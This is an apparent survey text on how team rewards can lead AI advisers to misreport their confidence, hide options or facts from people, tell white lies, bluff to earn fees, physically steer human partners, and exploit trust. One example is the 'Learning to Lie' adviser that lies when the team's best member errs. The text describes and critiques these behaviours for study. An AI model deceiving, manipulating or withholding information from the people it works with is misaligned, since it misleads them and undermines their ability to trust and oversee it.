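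The participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated. The researchers also assumed that people's reactions would stay the same throughout. And because the advice was more accurate than the people on every task, following it more often usually improved their answers. None of this would hold for, say, an experienced doctor who uses the same system every day and often knows better. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

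### Fitting confidence to people's biases

Later work tried to correct a more general bias. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) observes that an algorithm could learn a decision maker's version of this bias and change its recommendations to compensate. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested such a correction. They used a standard formula for the perceived value of a stated probability $p$,

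$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

with $\gamma = 0.71$, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. Under this formula, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. To make someone perceive 79%, the AI must therefore say 90%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw the chance that a borrower would repay. Calibrating the rain forecasts cut their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 but made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed them. Adding the correction for perception made decisions follow the forecasts significantly more closely in both experiments, although people didn't say they trusted the model more. Nizri and colleagues didn't measure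 whether people's decisions were better, so while the experiments show that distorted probabilities can influence behaviour, they don't show that a team reward would favour them.

Whether overstating or understating confidence earns an AI more reward also depends on when the reward is measured. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type of immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw properly calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured as the squared gap between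 stated probability and actual frequency, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

These participants had become less certain about the cells in general, without learning which ones were hard to classify. This helped because novices tend to be too certain. A reward for how well people later do alone would therefore have favoured understated confidence, while the reward for immediate results in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues favoured inflated confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* warns that its finding does not justify covert misreporting. It recommends keeping the accurate probability available and labelling any version altered for teaching.

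People's confidence in themselves can also drift towards an AI's stated confidence while they work with it, according to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). Most people whose calibration got worse as a result became too sure of themselves, and they then adopted the AI's correct predictions less often. In the threshold model, their $t$ had risen. An adviser that exaggerates to overcome a partner's resistance might therefore increase that resistance and have to exaggerate more for the same result. No experiment described here has tested whether training would produce this escalation.

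### Confidence that takes account of what the person knows

Even someone who interprets probabilities perfectly may make poor decisions with a calibrated AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes this to information only the person has. A doctor, for example, may know things about a patient that are missing from the AI's data. Suppose an AI estimates the chance of an infection, and the four combinations below are equally common.

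| AI's stated chance | Infected when the doctor doubts it | Infected when the doctor suspects it | Infected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% | 65% | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. But if treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of infection exceeds two-thirds, a doctor who suspects an infection should treat the patient when the AI reports 60% and not when it reports 70%, even though no sensible person would read the numbers that way.

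*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) introduced a condition that rules out such cases. The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if the outcome never becomes less likely as either or both of them become more confident. Writing $u$ for the person's confidence that the outcome will occur and $c$ for the AI's, alignment requires that

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid u, c) \le P(\text{outcome} \mid u', c') \quad \text{whenever } u \le u' \text{ and } c \le c'.$$

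One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would state 50% or 75% to a doctor who doubts the infection, and 70% or 65% to one who suspects it.

This adjustment also changes the report to suit the person, but unlike steering, it makes the numbers more accurate by including what the doctor knows. Vodrahalli and colleagues' steering moved the numbers away from the truth to offset how people would react. Alignment can be difficult in practice because the AI needs to know the doctor's opinion before it reports, and a doctor who doesn't realise that the number already includes that opinion may count it twice.

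*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a test of the idea in a card game with 703 participants. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, the 21 cards included too few red ones when the pile had more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when the pile had fewer.

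When players' first guess was the less likely colour, those in the more aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one. But these groups had also seen different cards, so the comparison is hard to interpret. In a fairer test, players still saw the misleading cards, but the AI was recalibrated to their confidence. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of final guesses on the better colour rose by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong among players who first guessed the better colour and weak among those who didn't.

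Alignment may matter more for learning. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez proved in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (May 2026) that when alignment is perfect, the best strategy is to act whenever the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold, which may differ for each level of the person's own confidence. The partner in the threshold model is then using the right kind of rule and only has to find the right thresholds. With four levels of human confidence and ten levels of AI confidence, the partner has to learn four thresholds instead of what to do in each of 40 situations.

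The researchers measured regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best strategy from the start. In the worst case, any learner's regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{HBT}$, where $H$ is the number of human confidence levels, $B$ is the number of AI confidence levels and $T$ is the number of rounds. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, which doesn't depend on $B$.

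They then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. Algorithms that looked for thresholds learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census task, where higher AI confidence didn't reliably mean that a high income was more likely. These tests had no human learners. The theory also assumes that the person always finds out the right answer and that the AI keeps reporting its confidence in the same way. The second assumption fails whenever a training update changes the AI's reports.

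### When the AI's reward and the person's interests differ

So far the reward has been for a right decision, which is also what the person wants. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) consider a predictor whose designer has other interests. The designer knows the true chance of an event in each case and issues a probability. The person takes that probability at face value and chooses the best action for it. The designer's payoff depends only on what the person does, not on whether the event happens, so it resembles an approval reward for accepted advice. The only constraint is a limit on the average ECE of the predictions.

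Suppose a shop recommends products that a customer has a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of liking, with each chance equally common. The customer buys when the stated chance is at least 80%. If the shop states the true chances, the customer buys a quarter of the time. If it says 80% for both the 70% and the 90% products, the customer buys half the time, and the predictions are still perfectly calibrated.

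If an ECE of 0.05 is allowed, the shop can also say 80% for two-thirds of the 50% products, and the customer buys two-thirds of the time. Claims of 80% then come true 72.5% of the time. With an ECE of 0.074, which Vodrahalli and colleagues describe as roughly calibrated, the shop could say 80% for almost all of the 50% products. The average error can therefore be small while the effect on behaviour is large, because the designer can put all of the error where it changes decisions.

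Feng and Tang prove that there is always a best predictor that overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is exact in between. The proof rests on two ideas. First, the designer can group cases together and state their average without using any of the budget, as the shop did with the 70% and 90% products. The designer gains by merging cases into a middle prediction whenever the payoff there is higher than the average payoff from the predictions on either side. Once no such gains are left, the payoffs at the predictions still in use lie on a curve that bends upwards, like a bowl.

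Second, moving a prediction by one point uses the same amount of the budget wherever the prediction lies, so the designer uses the budget where a point adds most to the payoff. A bowl-shaped curve is steepest at its ends, so the designer gains most by moving high predictions up and low predictions down. In the flatter middle, an error adds too little to justify the budget it uses. If the designer moves predictions at both ends, the gain per point must be the same at each, because otherwise the designer would shift some of the error to the end with the larger gain.

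Sometimes only one of the two regions contains false predictions. The shop never gains from a lower prediction, so it only overstates. An insurer that profits when customers see some risks as very high and others as negligible might do both. A larger budget can also help the person. Feng and Tang construct a case in which the person does better with a slightly miscalibrated predictor than with the perfectly calibrated one that is best for the designer, because changing the budget also changes which cases the designer groups together.

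They also suggest that their theorem explains why neural networks are often overconfident about high probabilities and underconfident about low ones. This is speculative, because the theorem assumes a payoff that doesn't depend on whether the predictions come true, while the losses developers normally use to train such networks do. A team reward also depends on whether the predictions come true, so the theorem doesn't describe it either.

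The customer in this model never becomes suspicious, but Arghal and colleagues analyse a user who knows that the agent may be bluffing to earn its fee, and who can find out whether it would succeed only by giving it the task. They prove that honesty can't be a stable outcome in their two-round game. If the user believed that every confident report was honest, the user would attribute a failure to bad luck, so bluffing wouldn't damage the agent's reputation and the agent would start to bluff. The agent might also understate its confidence, but only if the user believed that fewer than half of such agents were honest.

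A partner who learns how the AI exaggerates can correct for it when the two want the same thing, but this user often can't. In an experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a language model gave confident reports on nearly all the tasks it would probably complete and on more than half of those it would probably fail. The researchers calculated that a user who believed these reports would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would recover less than a third of that loss, because the bluffs looked the same as the model's other confident reports.

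## Withholding or distorting information about the situation

An AI can mislead its partner about facts as well as about its confidence. It may know which software will run on a machine, or which rooms of a damaged building are empty, and it can share these facts, hide them or state something false. The shop in Feng and Tang's model misled its customer because their goals differed, and the adviser in the opening case gained by exaggerating because its partner misjudged honest reports. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may have to hide information even from a perfectly rational person whose goals it fully shares.

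### Shared goals and private information

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work for the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn the person's preferences from the person's actions. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the situation and can affect what the other sees. A player's policy chooses each action based on everything that player has seen and done, and a pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward. The shared reward is an ideal team reward because it includes everything the person cares about, while a developer's reward would normally include only what the developer can measure.

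According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments with games of this kind had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. But partial observability makes optimal policies extremely hard to compute in general, so the theorems describe how an ideal assistant would behave, and a trained one may behave differently.

Observation interference means acting so that the person learns less than they would have from another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. "Less" has an exact meaning here. Let $P(o \mid s)$ be the chance that the person observes $o$ when the world is in state $s$. A second signal $\hat P$ is at most as informative if someone who saw only $o$ could produce it by some random procedure $F$:

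$$\hat P(\hat o \mid s) = \sum_o F(\hat o \mid o)\,P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The procedure can't depend on $s$, so it can blur or delete information but can't add any.

Often the best assistant has no reason to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on even though this reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can reward hiding failures from raters.

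Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees. The person knows everything the assistant knows, so they can work out what it would have hidden and act as if they hadn't seen it. Showing them more therefore can't make the result worse.

### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

Now suppose the assistant knows something the person doesn't. The person wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. Only some of them work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can see which ones do, but it can't tell the person and can only remove versions from the list. The person then picks one, and both get a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

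If the list has six versions and two of them work, a person who picks at random succeeds a third of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant first deletes the four that don't work. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves deleting versions. The players don't need a secret code, because the person can take the list at face value and pick anything on it.

Each deletion is interference, since the full list contains everything in the shortened one. But a person who knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if some other policy, with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, would leave a person who knows which policy the assistant follows better informed. By this definition, the policy of deleting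 the incompatible versions does not interfere, although each deletion does.

This definition also covers some failures to act. If an assistant knows a door is locked and never tries it, the person misses a chance to learn that it is locked, even though trying it would have changed nothing else.

Every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this second sense. This theorem extends the classic result that extra information never hurts a single decision maker who can use it perfectly.

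If the assistant could communicate with the person without limit or effort on either side, it would also have no need for interfering actions. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text. In the CUDA example, though, the assistant could make the short list accurate just by changing its heading from "available versions" to "compatible versions". Someone who believed the "available versions" heading would still install the right software, but might later tell a colleague that a version doesn't exist.

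### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere because the person knows something it doesn't. In another example, a person chooses between two computers in a cluster. Each computer uses either graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by either AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine on the person's behalf.

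If the person sees two CPU machines, they pick their preferred brand, and the assistant learns nothing about which type of machine they will want later. The assistant can instead make one of the machines look like a GPU machine, so that the person's choice shows which type they prefer, which matters more to them than brand. In the version Emmons and colleagues work out, getting the preferred brand now is worth 1 and getting the preferred type later is worth 10. If each preference is equally likely, the disguise lowers the average value of the first choice by 0.5, because the person can no longer choose by brand, and raises that of the later choice by 5, because the assistant no longer has to guess the type.

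This is harder to defend than shortening a list, because the label on the machine is false. It also counts as interference under both definitions. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help, since the missing information has to come from the person.

There is an optimal pair of policies without the disguise, but it requires an odd code. Faced with two CPU machines, the person would pick the first to signal a preference for GPUs and the second to signal a preference for CPUs, whatever the brands. Nobody would do this without agreeing on it beforehand, but such agreements can be valuable. In a simpler assistance game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms that let a person and an assistant learn to work together. Over $T$ rounds, their regret, measured against about 63% of the best possible reward, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If they start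 with a shared code linking the person's actions to the assistant's policies, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 with the shared code and 1,000 without it.

An easier remedy is for the assistant to ask the person. Emmons and colleagues prove that with free communication in both directions, the person can choose what they like and the assistant need not interfere. They object that asking before every decision would be tiresome. But the assistant would learn as much from a single question about GPUs as it does from the disguise, and the person would still get their preferred brand.

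### Giving less information to people who make mistakes

The last of the three incentives comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model, Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If two options differ in expected utility by $d$, the chance of picking the better one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become almost certain to choose well. At any given $\beta$, they make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

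Suppose a person must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so its reader knows the better setting is worth 4 on average. With $\beta = 1$, the results are as follows.

| What the person reads | Value of the better setting | Chance of picking it | Expected utility |
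|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, both cases averaged | 4 on average | 86.5% | 3.86 |

Someone who always chose the better setting would get 4, so the summary roughly halves the loss from mistakes, from 0.14 to 0.07. It helps because it hides that the choice is sometimes unimportant, so the person always chooses as carefully as if 4 were at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't depend on length.

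In this example, the most error-prone people do better with the manual than with the summary. At $\beta = 0.5$, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52. People this unreliable make many mistakes even when 4 is at stake, and with the manual they are more careful when 7 is at stake. For $\beta$ close to zero, the gain over random guessing is $\beta$ times the variance of the two options' values, or $6.25\beta$ for the manual and $4\beta$ for the summary.

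Emmons and colleagues prove both halves of this pattern more generally. They show that people who choose almost at random never do worse with extra information, while reliable but imperfect people do better without it if it concerns only how much better the best option is. (The printed statement of the second result has its inequality reversed, but the proof and the example both support the direction given here.) As $\beta$ grows further, the value of both documents approaches 4 and the summary's advantage vanishes.

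For every level of $\beta$, however, there is some game in which the best assistant interferes. Neither player has private information in these games, so communication can't remove the incentive to interfere. The incentive disappears only if the person chooses perfectly. As in the threshold model, the team reward favours a less informative report because of how the person decides, but here the assistant can improve the result without saying anything false.

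### Staying calibrated despite interference

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs. Suppose that, for the installation that works half the time, the assistant always hides the error message. Someone who knows this sees a blank screen, correctly puts the chance of success at 50% and doesn't run the experiment. But someone who thinks failures always produce a message will take the blank screen as proof of success and run the experiment, losing 0.5 on average.

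The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment. A person who knows what the assistant does in every situation can work out how likely each observation is in each state of the world, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the assistant's policy changes between rounds, the person also needs to know the starting policy and the rule for changing it. A person who has only probabilities over possible policies will have calibrated beliefs if those probabilities are calibrated.

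A person who knows an assistant's policy can learn even from a signal the assistant has fabricated. For example, a display might show a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better evidence about the temperature could replace each number with its own estimate. This destroys the original signal, but a person who knows the assistant does this learns more about the temperature.

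Few users could meet these conditions, because they would have to know what a trained network does in every situation and how each training update changes it. Experience may not make up for this missing knowledge. The participants in *Learning to Trust* could compare each stated confidence with the right answer, but someone who installs a working version of CUDA gets no sign that the list was once longer.

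### An experiment with five products

Hiding things can also destroy information the person would have used. To study this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products before the person chooses. Its best approach is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. The person then picks among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, based on the first quality.

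The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the expected reward in each setting. When the assistant knew the second quality of two of the five products and the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. With more rational people, hiding too many products wasted what they knew. Each hidden product lowered the reward when the assistant had no private information, and the assistant gained more from hiding products as its private information increased.

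The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. The table gives the average value of the chosen product for a person who picks at random and for one who always picks the product with the highest first quality.

| Products hidden | Random choice, assistant knows 2 | Best-looking choice, assistant knows 0 | Best-looking choice, assistant knows 2 | Best-looking choice, assistant knows 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
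| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the assistant that knows all five could tell the person the second qualities, the average would rise to 1.48. Hiding products therefore achieves a little over half of what honest communication could.

In this game, where the assistant can take away options, it interferes most with the least rational people. In the manual example, where it could only conceal how much was at stake, it interfered with them least. So there is no general rule that an assistant should withhold more from people who make more mistakes. The people in these examples are all mathematical models, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work.

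The question already matters in practice because AI assistants search the web and return only summaries. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### White lies in a rescue team

A robot might also say something false because it helps the team. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) shows how existing planning methods could produce such lies. A planning robot has a model of its task, including the map and its own abilities, and an estimate of its human teammate's model of the task. If its plan looks strange to the human, the robot searches for the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look like the best one. Normally it can use only facts that it takes to be true, but without that restriction the same search can produce lies.

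A sequel, *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, gives the example of a commander who asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and wonders why the robot is taking a detour. An honest explanation has to mention rubble in two places, while a false one needs only one statement, either that rubble blocks the door to the pool or that there is no such door. Even the shortest honest explanation can leave out something important, such as a collapsed wall that seems to offer another way in. The plan may then look strange again once the commander learns of the wall.

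The robot has to search through more options to find a lie than to find a true correction. If the two models differ in five facts, it has $2^5 = 32$ sets of true corrections to consider. If it can add or deny anything in two models of 20 facts each, there may be as many as $2^{40}$ sets, about a trillion.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to imagine two searchers who are looking for survivors in a building after an earthquake and can communicate only a little. In one scenario, which the researchers call belief shaping, a searcher falsely reports that an area is already explored and clear so that the other will search elsewhere. In another, a searcher tells a white lie, blaming a detour on a blocked door instead of listing all the rubble. In the last, a searcher blocks the teammate's path so that the teammate has to open a door that only they have the key to. One group judged a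 human misleading another human, a second a robot misleading a human, and a third a human misleading a robot.

People split into camps for and against belief shaping, and the split was similar in all three groups, whether or not the teammate would find out. White lies were more popular, and about 60% approved of telling one to a robot. Approval disappeared when the teammate was a human who was likely to discover the lie. About 60% also approved of blocking the path when the victim was a robot, and fewer approved when it was a human.

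*When is it OK for AI to lie?* (ASU News, 2019) overstates the results when it says they indicate that the public feels positive about AI lying for the greater good. Opinion was divided, and only 50 people judged a robot that misled a human. Participants also read in the questions that the falsehood made the team or the explanation more effective, so their answers measure tolerance for lies that work. The question about the blocked path used the phrase "untrue information", although nobody in that scenario gives any.

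People supported a true explanation much more clearly than the lie about the door. The searcher could say that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. This explanation is short, although the searcher hadn't used this fact to plan the route. Only 15% of those who judged two humans objected, and support was even higher when a robot gave the explanation.

*Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) surveyed 424 people in the United States about deception at work by lawyers, marketers, secretaries and spokespeople. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings of how permissible the deception was differed by only 0.02 points between AI and human deceivers. Ratings also did not differ significantly when people imagined themselves as the target. But these agents misled people on behalf of an employer or client. The marketing system, for example, exploited many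 people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third. The survey therefore gives little evidence about what people would accept from a teammate.

### Whether to permit such lies

A utilitarian may think a robot's false report is justified if it sends searchers where they find more survivors. The robot may have better sensors than its teammate and too little time to explain. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that a lie may be preferable just because it is shorter, even when the robot could send the truth. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), Kambhampati imagines a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. This goes further because the assistant also decides what its user ought to want.

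The argument from brevity is weak in the researchers' own scenarios. The sentence about the unconnected blocks was as short as the lie about the door, and a searcher who wants an area left alone could say "leave the north side to me", which is also safer than saying that the north side is clear. A cooperative teammate who knew the robot's habits might take the false report to mean that the area was either clear or the robot's responsibility, and still search elsewhere. But if the robot then broke down, the teammate wouldn't know whether anyone had searched the north side.

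The robot may also be wrong about what helps. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a faulty sensor or an overlooked fact could cause a well-meant lie to end badly, and that people may judge the lie more harshly than an honest mistake. A teammate who believes the lie also loses the chance to notice the robot's error.

Lies also make honest reports less useful. If one in ten of a robot's "clear" reports is false, a teammate who learns this has to doubt the other nine, and may search those rooms again. In their sequel, Chakraborti and Kambhampati concede that deception is hard to justify over repeated interactions unless its designers can measure the effect on trust. Sarkadi and colleagues cite evidence that well-meant lies can strengthen trust in the liar's kindness but weaken trust in the liar's integrity. When a robot says that a room is clear, its teammate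 mainly needs to trust the robot's integrity.

Doctors have the longest experience with such lies. An ancient Hippocratic text advises them to conceal most things from their patients, and placebos can work because patients believe in them. But support for deceiving patients has fallen sharply, partly because placebos depend on trust, which erodes once people know that doctors deceive them. Consent is another problem. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court held a surgeon liable for not warning a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and she didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid such lies or obtain people's consent in advance. They also note that a doctor's authority is supposed to end when the patient recovers, while a robot teammate's influence has no natural limit.

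A simpler rule would forbid the lies but allow the useful simplifications. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. An honest robot could still give the short summary of a manual or the sentence about the unconnected blocks, but it couldn't call an unsearched room clear, even to help the team. The rule wouldn't prevent misleading omissions, so designers would still have to decide what the robot must disclose.

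Chakraborti and Kambhampati say a robot will tell such lies only if someone deliberately programs it to. This is plausible for a planner whose designers allow it to use only true statements. A system that learns from a team reward has no such restriction unless its developers add one. A false "clear" that improves the team's results could become more common without anyone programming it, like the inflated 80% in the opening case.

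## Agents that learn to influence a partner or win its trust

A team reward can teach an AI to misreport its confidence only if the AI discovers which reports change what its partner does. Several experiments have examined how agents learn to influence a partner, but they differ in what was rewarded, what the agent could report, and whether the partner was a real person.

### Steering a cook without words

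In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players make soup together. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Players can only move, stand still and handle objects, so the agent couldn't report anything to its partner. The agent's reward was the team's score.

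The agents didn't practise with people. They learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings, in this case of pairs of people playing the game. The method estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, by looking for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $a'$ is the agent's next action, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

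This equation can combine events from different games. Suppose a player in one recording picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down near their partner. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. The second recording shows that a plate within the partner's reach is valuable, and the first shows how to put one there. The method can therefore learn to pass plates to its partner even if nobody in the recordings did so on purpose.

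To test the agents, the researchers changed the scoring rules without telling the ten human players. In one version of the game, a soup earned double points if the human delivered it. In the other, it earned double if it contained only tomatoes. The researchers compared the offline-trained agent with agents trained by imitating all the recorded players, imitating only the best games, or practising with other AI agents. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the offline-trained agent averaged 220 points in the delivery version, about 50% more than with the next best training method. They averaged 165 in the tomato version, about double the other teams' scores.

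In the delivery version, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner. In one game, the partner put down an onion to use the plate and serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that no one passed a plate this way in the recordings.

They then trained an agent that also inferred its partner's current strategy from recent moves. In kitchens where players could get in each other's way, the agent blocked the path to the onions until its partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. It scored roughly 50% more than an agent that considered only the current state of the game. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the better scores came from changing what people did.

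The study shows that a team reward can teach an agent to steer people without any example of successful steering. It doesn't show that such a reward leads to false reports, because the researchers had created the human players' bias by hiding the scoring rule, and one true sentence about tomatoes could have corrected it. The same method could in principle teach an agent to exaggerate, and would need only recordings in which some reports happened to be too high and some people followed confident advice.

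Micah Carroll, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the study, warned Science News Explores that blocking people's access to places or information could be dangerous outside a game, even when the AI is trying to help. Carroll added that people don't yet have good ways to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept.

### Spending a team's trust

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) gave an AI adviser more reward when its team did badly. The adviser worked on trivia questions with three people who didn't know this. In each round, the people answered alone, saw the adviser's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the adviser. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right. Everyone then saw the correct answer.

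The adviser gave an answer but did not report its confidence. For the first ten rounds, it was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose in each round whether to give a right or wrong answer. A wrong answer could hurt the team immediately, but it also reduced the trust that the adviser needed for later lies.

The adviser planned its lies using a model of how people's trust changes. One version of the model came from psychology. Before adjusting for the fact that teammates compete for the same points, Musaffar and colleagues set the average level of trust at

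$$\frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ count the adviser's right and wrong answers, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly people react to each. If both weights are 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give a trust of 0.75, and another wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. The other version was a small neural network fitted to the points people had actually given.

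The adviser lied only in rounds when the team's most accurate member so far was wrong, and it gave the same wrong answer as that person. Both versions lowered the teams' scores, and the neural network lowered them more. People learned to distrust the adviser, but only after it had done much of the harm.

The experiment shows that an AI can use a modest amount of data to learn how trust changes, and then exploit what it has learned. It doesn't show that a team reward would lead to the same behaviour. This adviser had access to the correct answers, so its best plan with a team reward would have been to give the right answer every time, which would have raised both the score and the team's trust.

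The attack also relied on immediate feedback, because the adviser's model of trust required information about who had been right in each round. Without feedback, such an attack would be harder to plan but also harder for people to notice. Jones and colleagues found that students who received no feedback followed a consistently wrong assistant about as often as a reliable one.

### Advisers that stay silent

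A team reward can also teach an adviser when to say nothing. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) designed an adviser for experts such as doctors, who first make their own decision and may then receive a recommendation. Like the adviser in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, it uses a model of when its partner accepts advice. Its training minimises the pair's errors plus the time and effort that disagreements take.

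In the notation of the threshold model, $p$ is the adviser's chance of being right, $h$ is the person's, and $s(q)$ is the chance that the person follows advice stated with confidence $q$. If $\alpha$ is the cost of a disagreement, measured in wrong decisions, the adviser should contradict the person when

$$(p-h)\,s(q) > \alpha.$$

Suppose a doctor and the adviser disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the adviser has a 70% chance of being right. The doctor then has a 30% chance, so $p-h$ is 0.4. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, so that ten disagreements count as much as one wrong diagnosis. If the doctor follows such advice half the time, the expected gain from speaking is 0.2, which exceeds $\alpha$. If the doctor follows it only 20% of the time, the gain is 0.08 and the adviser should stay silent.

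Wolczynski and colleagues tested an adviser with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and employees leaving their jobs. Their adviser improved on the expert's unaided results or at least did little harm. An adviser trained only to be accurate could leave the pair worse off than the expert alone, even when it was more accurate than the expert.

Selective advice differs from misreporting because this adviser can't choose what confidence to state. Each recommendation comes from an explicit rule, and its confidence is the share of training cases in which that rule was right. Suppose the stubborn doctor would follow advice half the time if it came with 90% confidence. An adviser that could state any confidence $q$ would gain by claiming 90%, but this one has to find a rule that was right in 90% of training cases or give no advice. When the researchers simulated an overconfident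 doctor, training produced advice that was more confident and more accurate.

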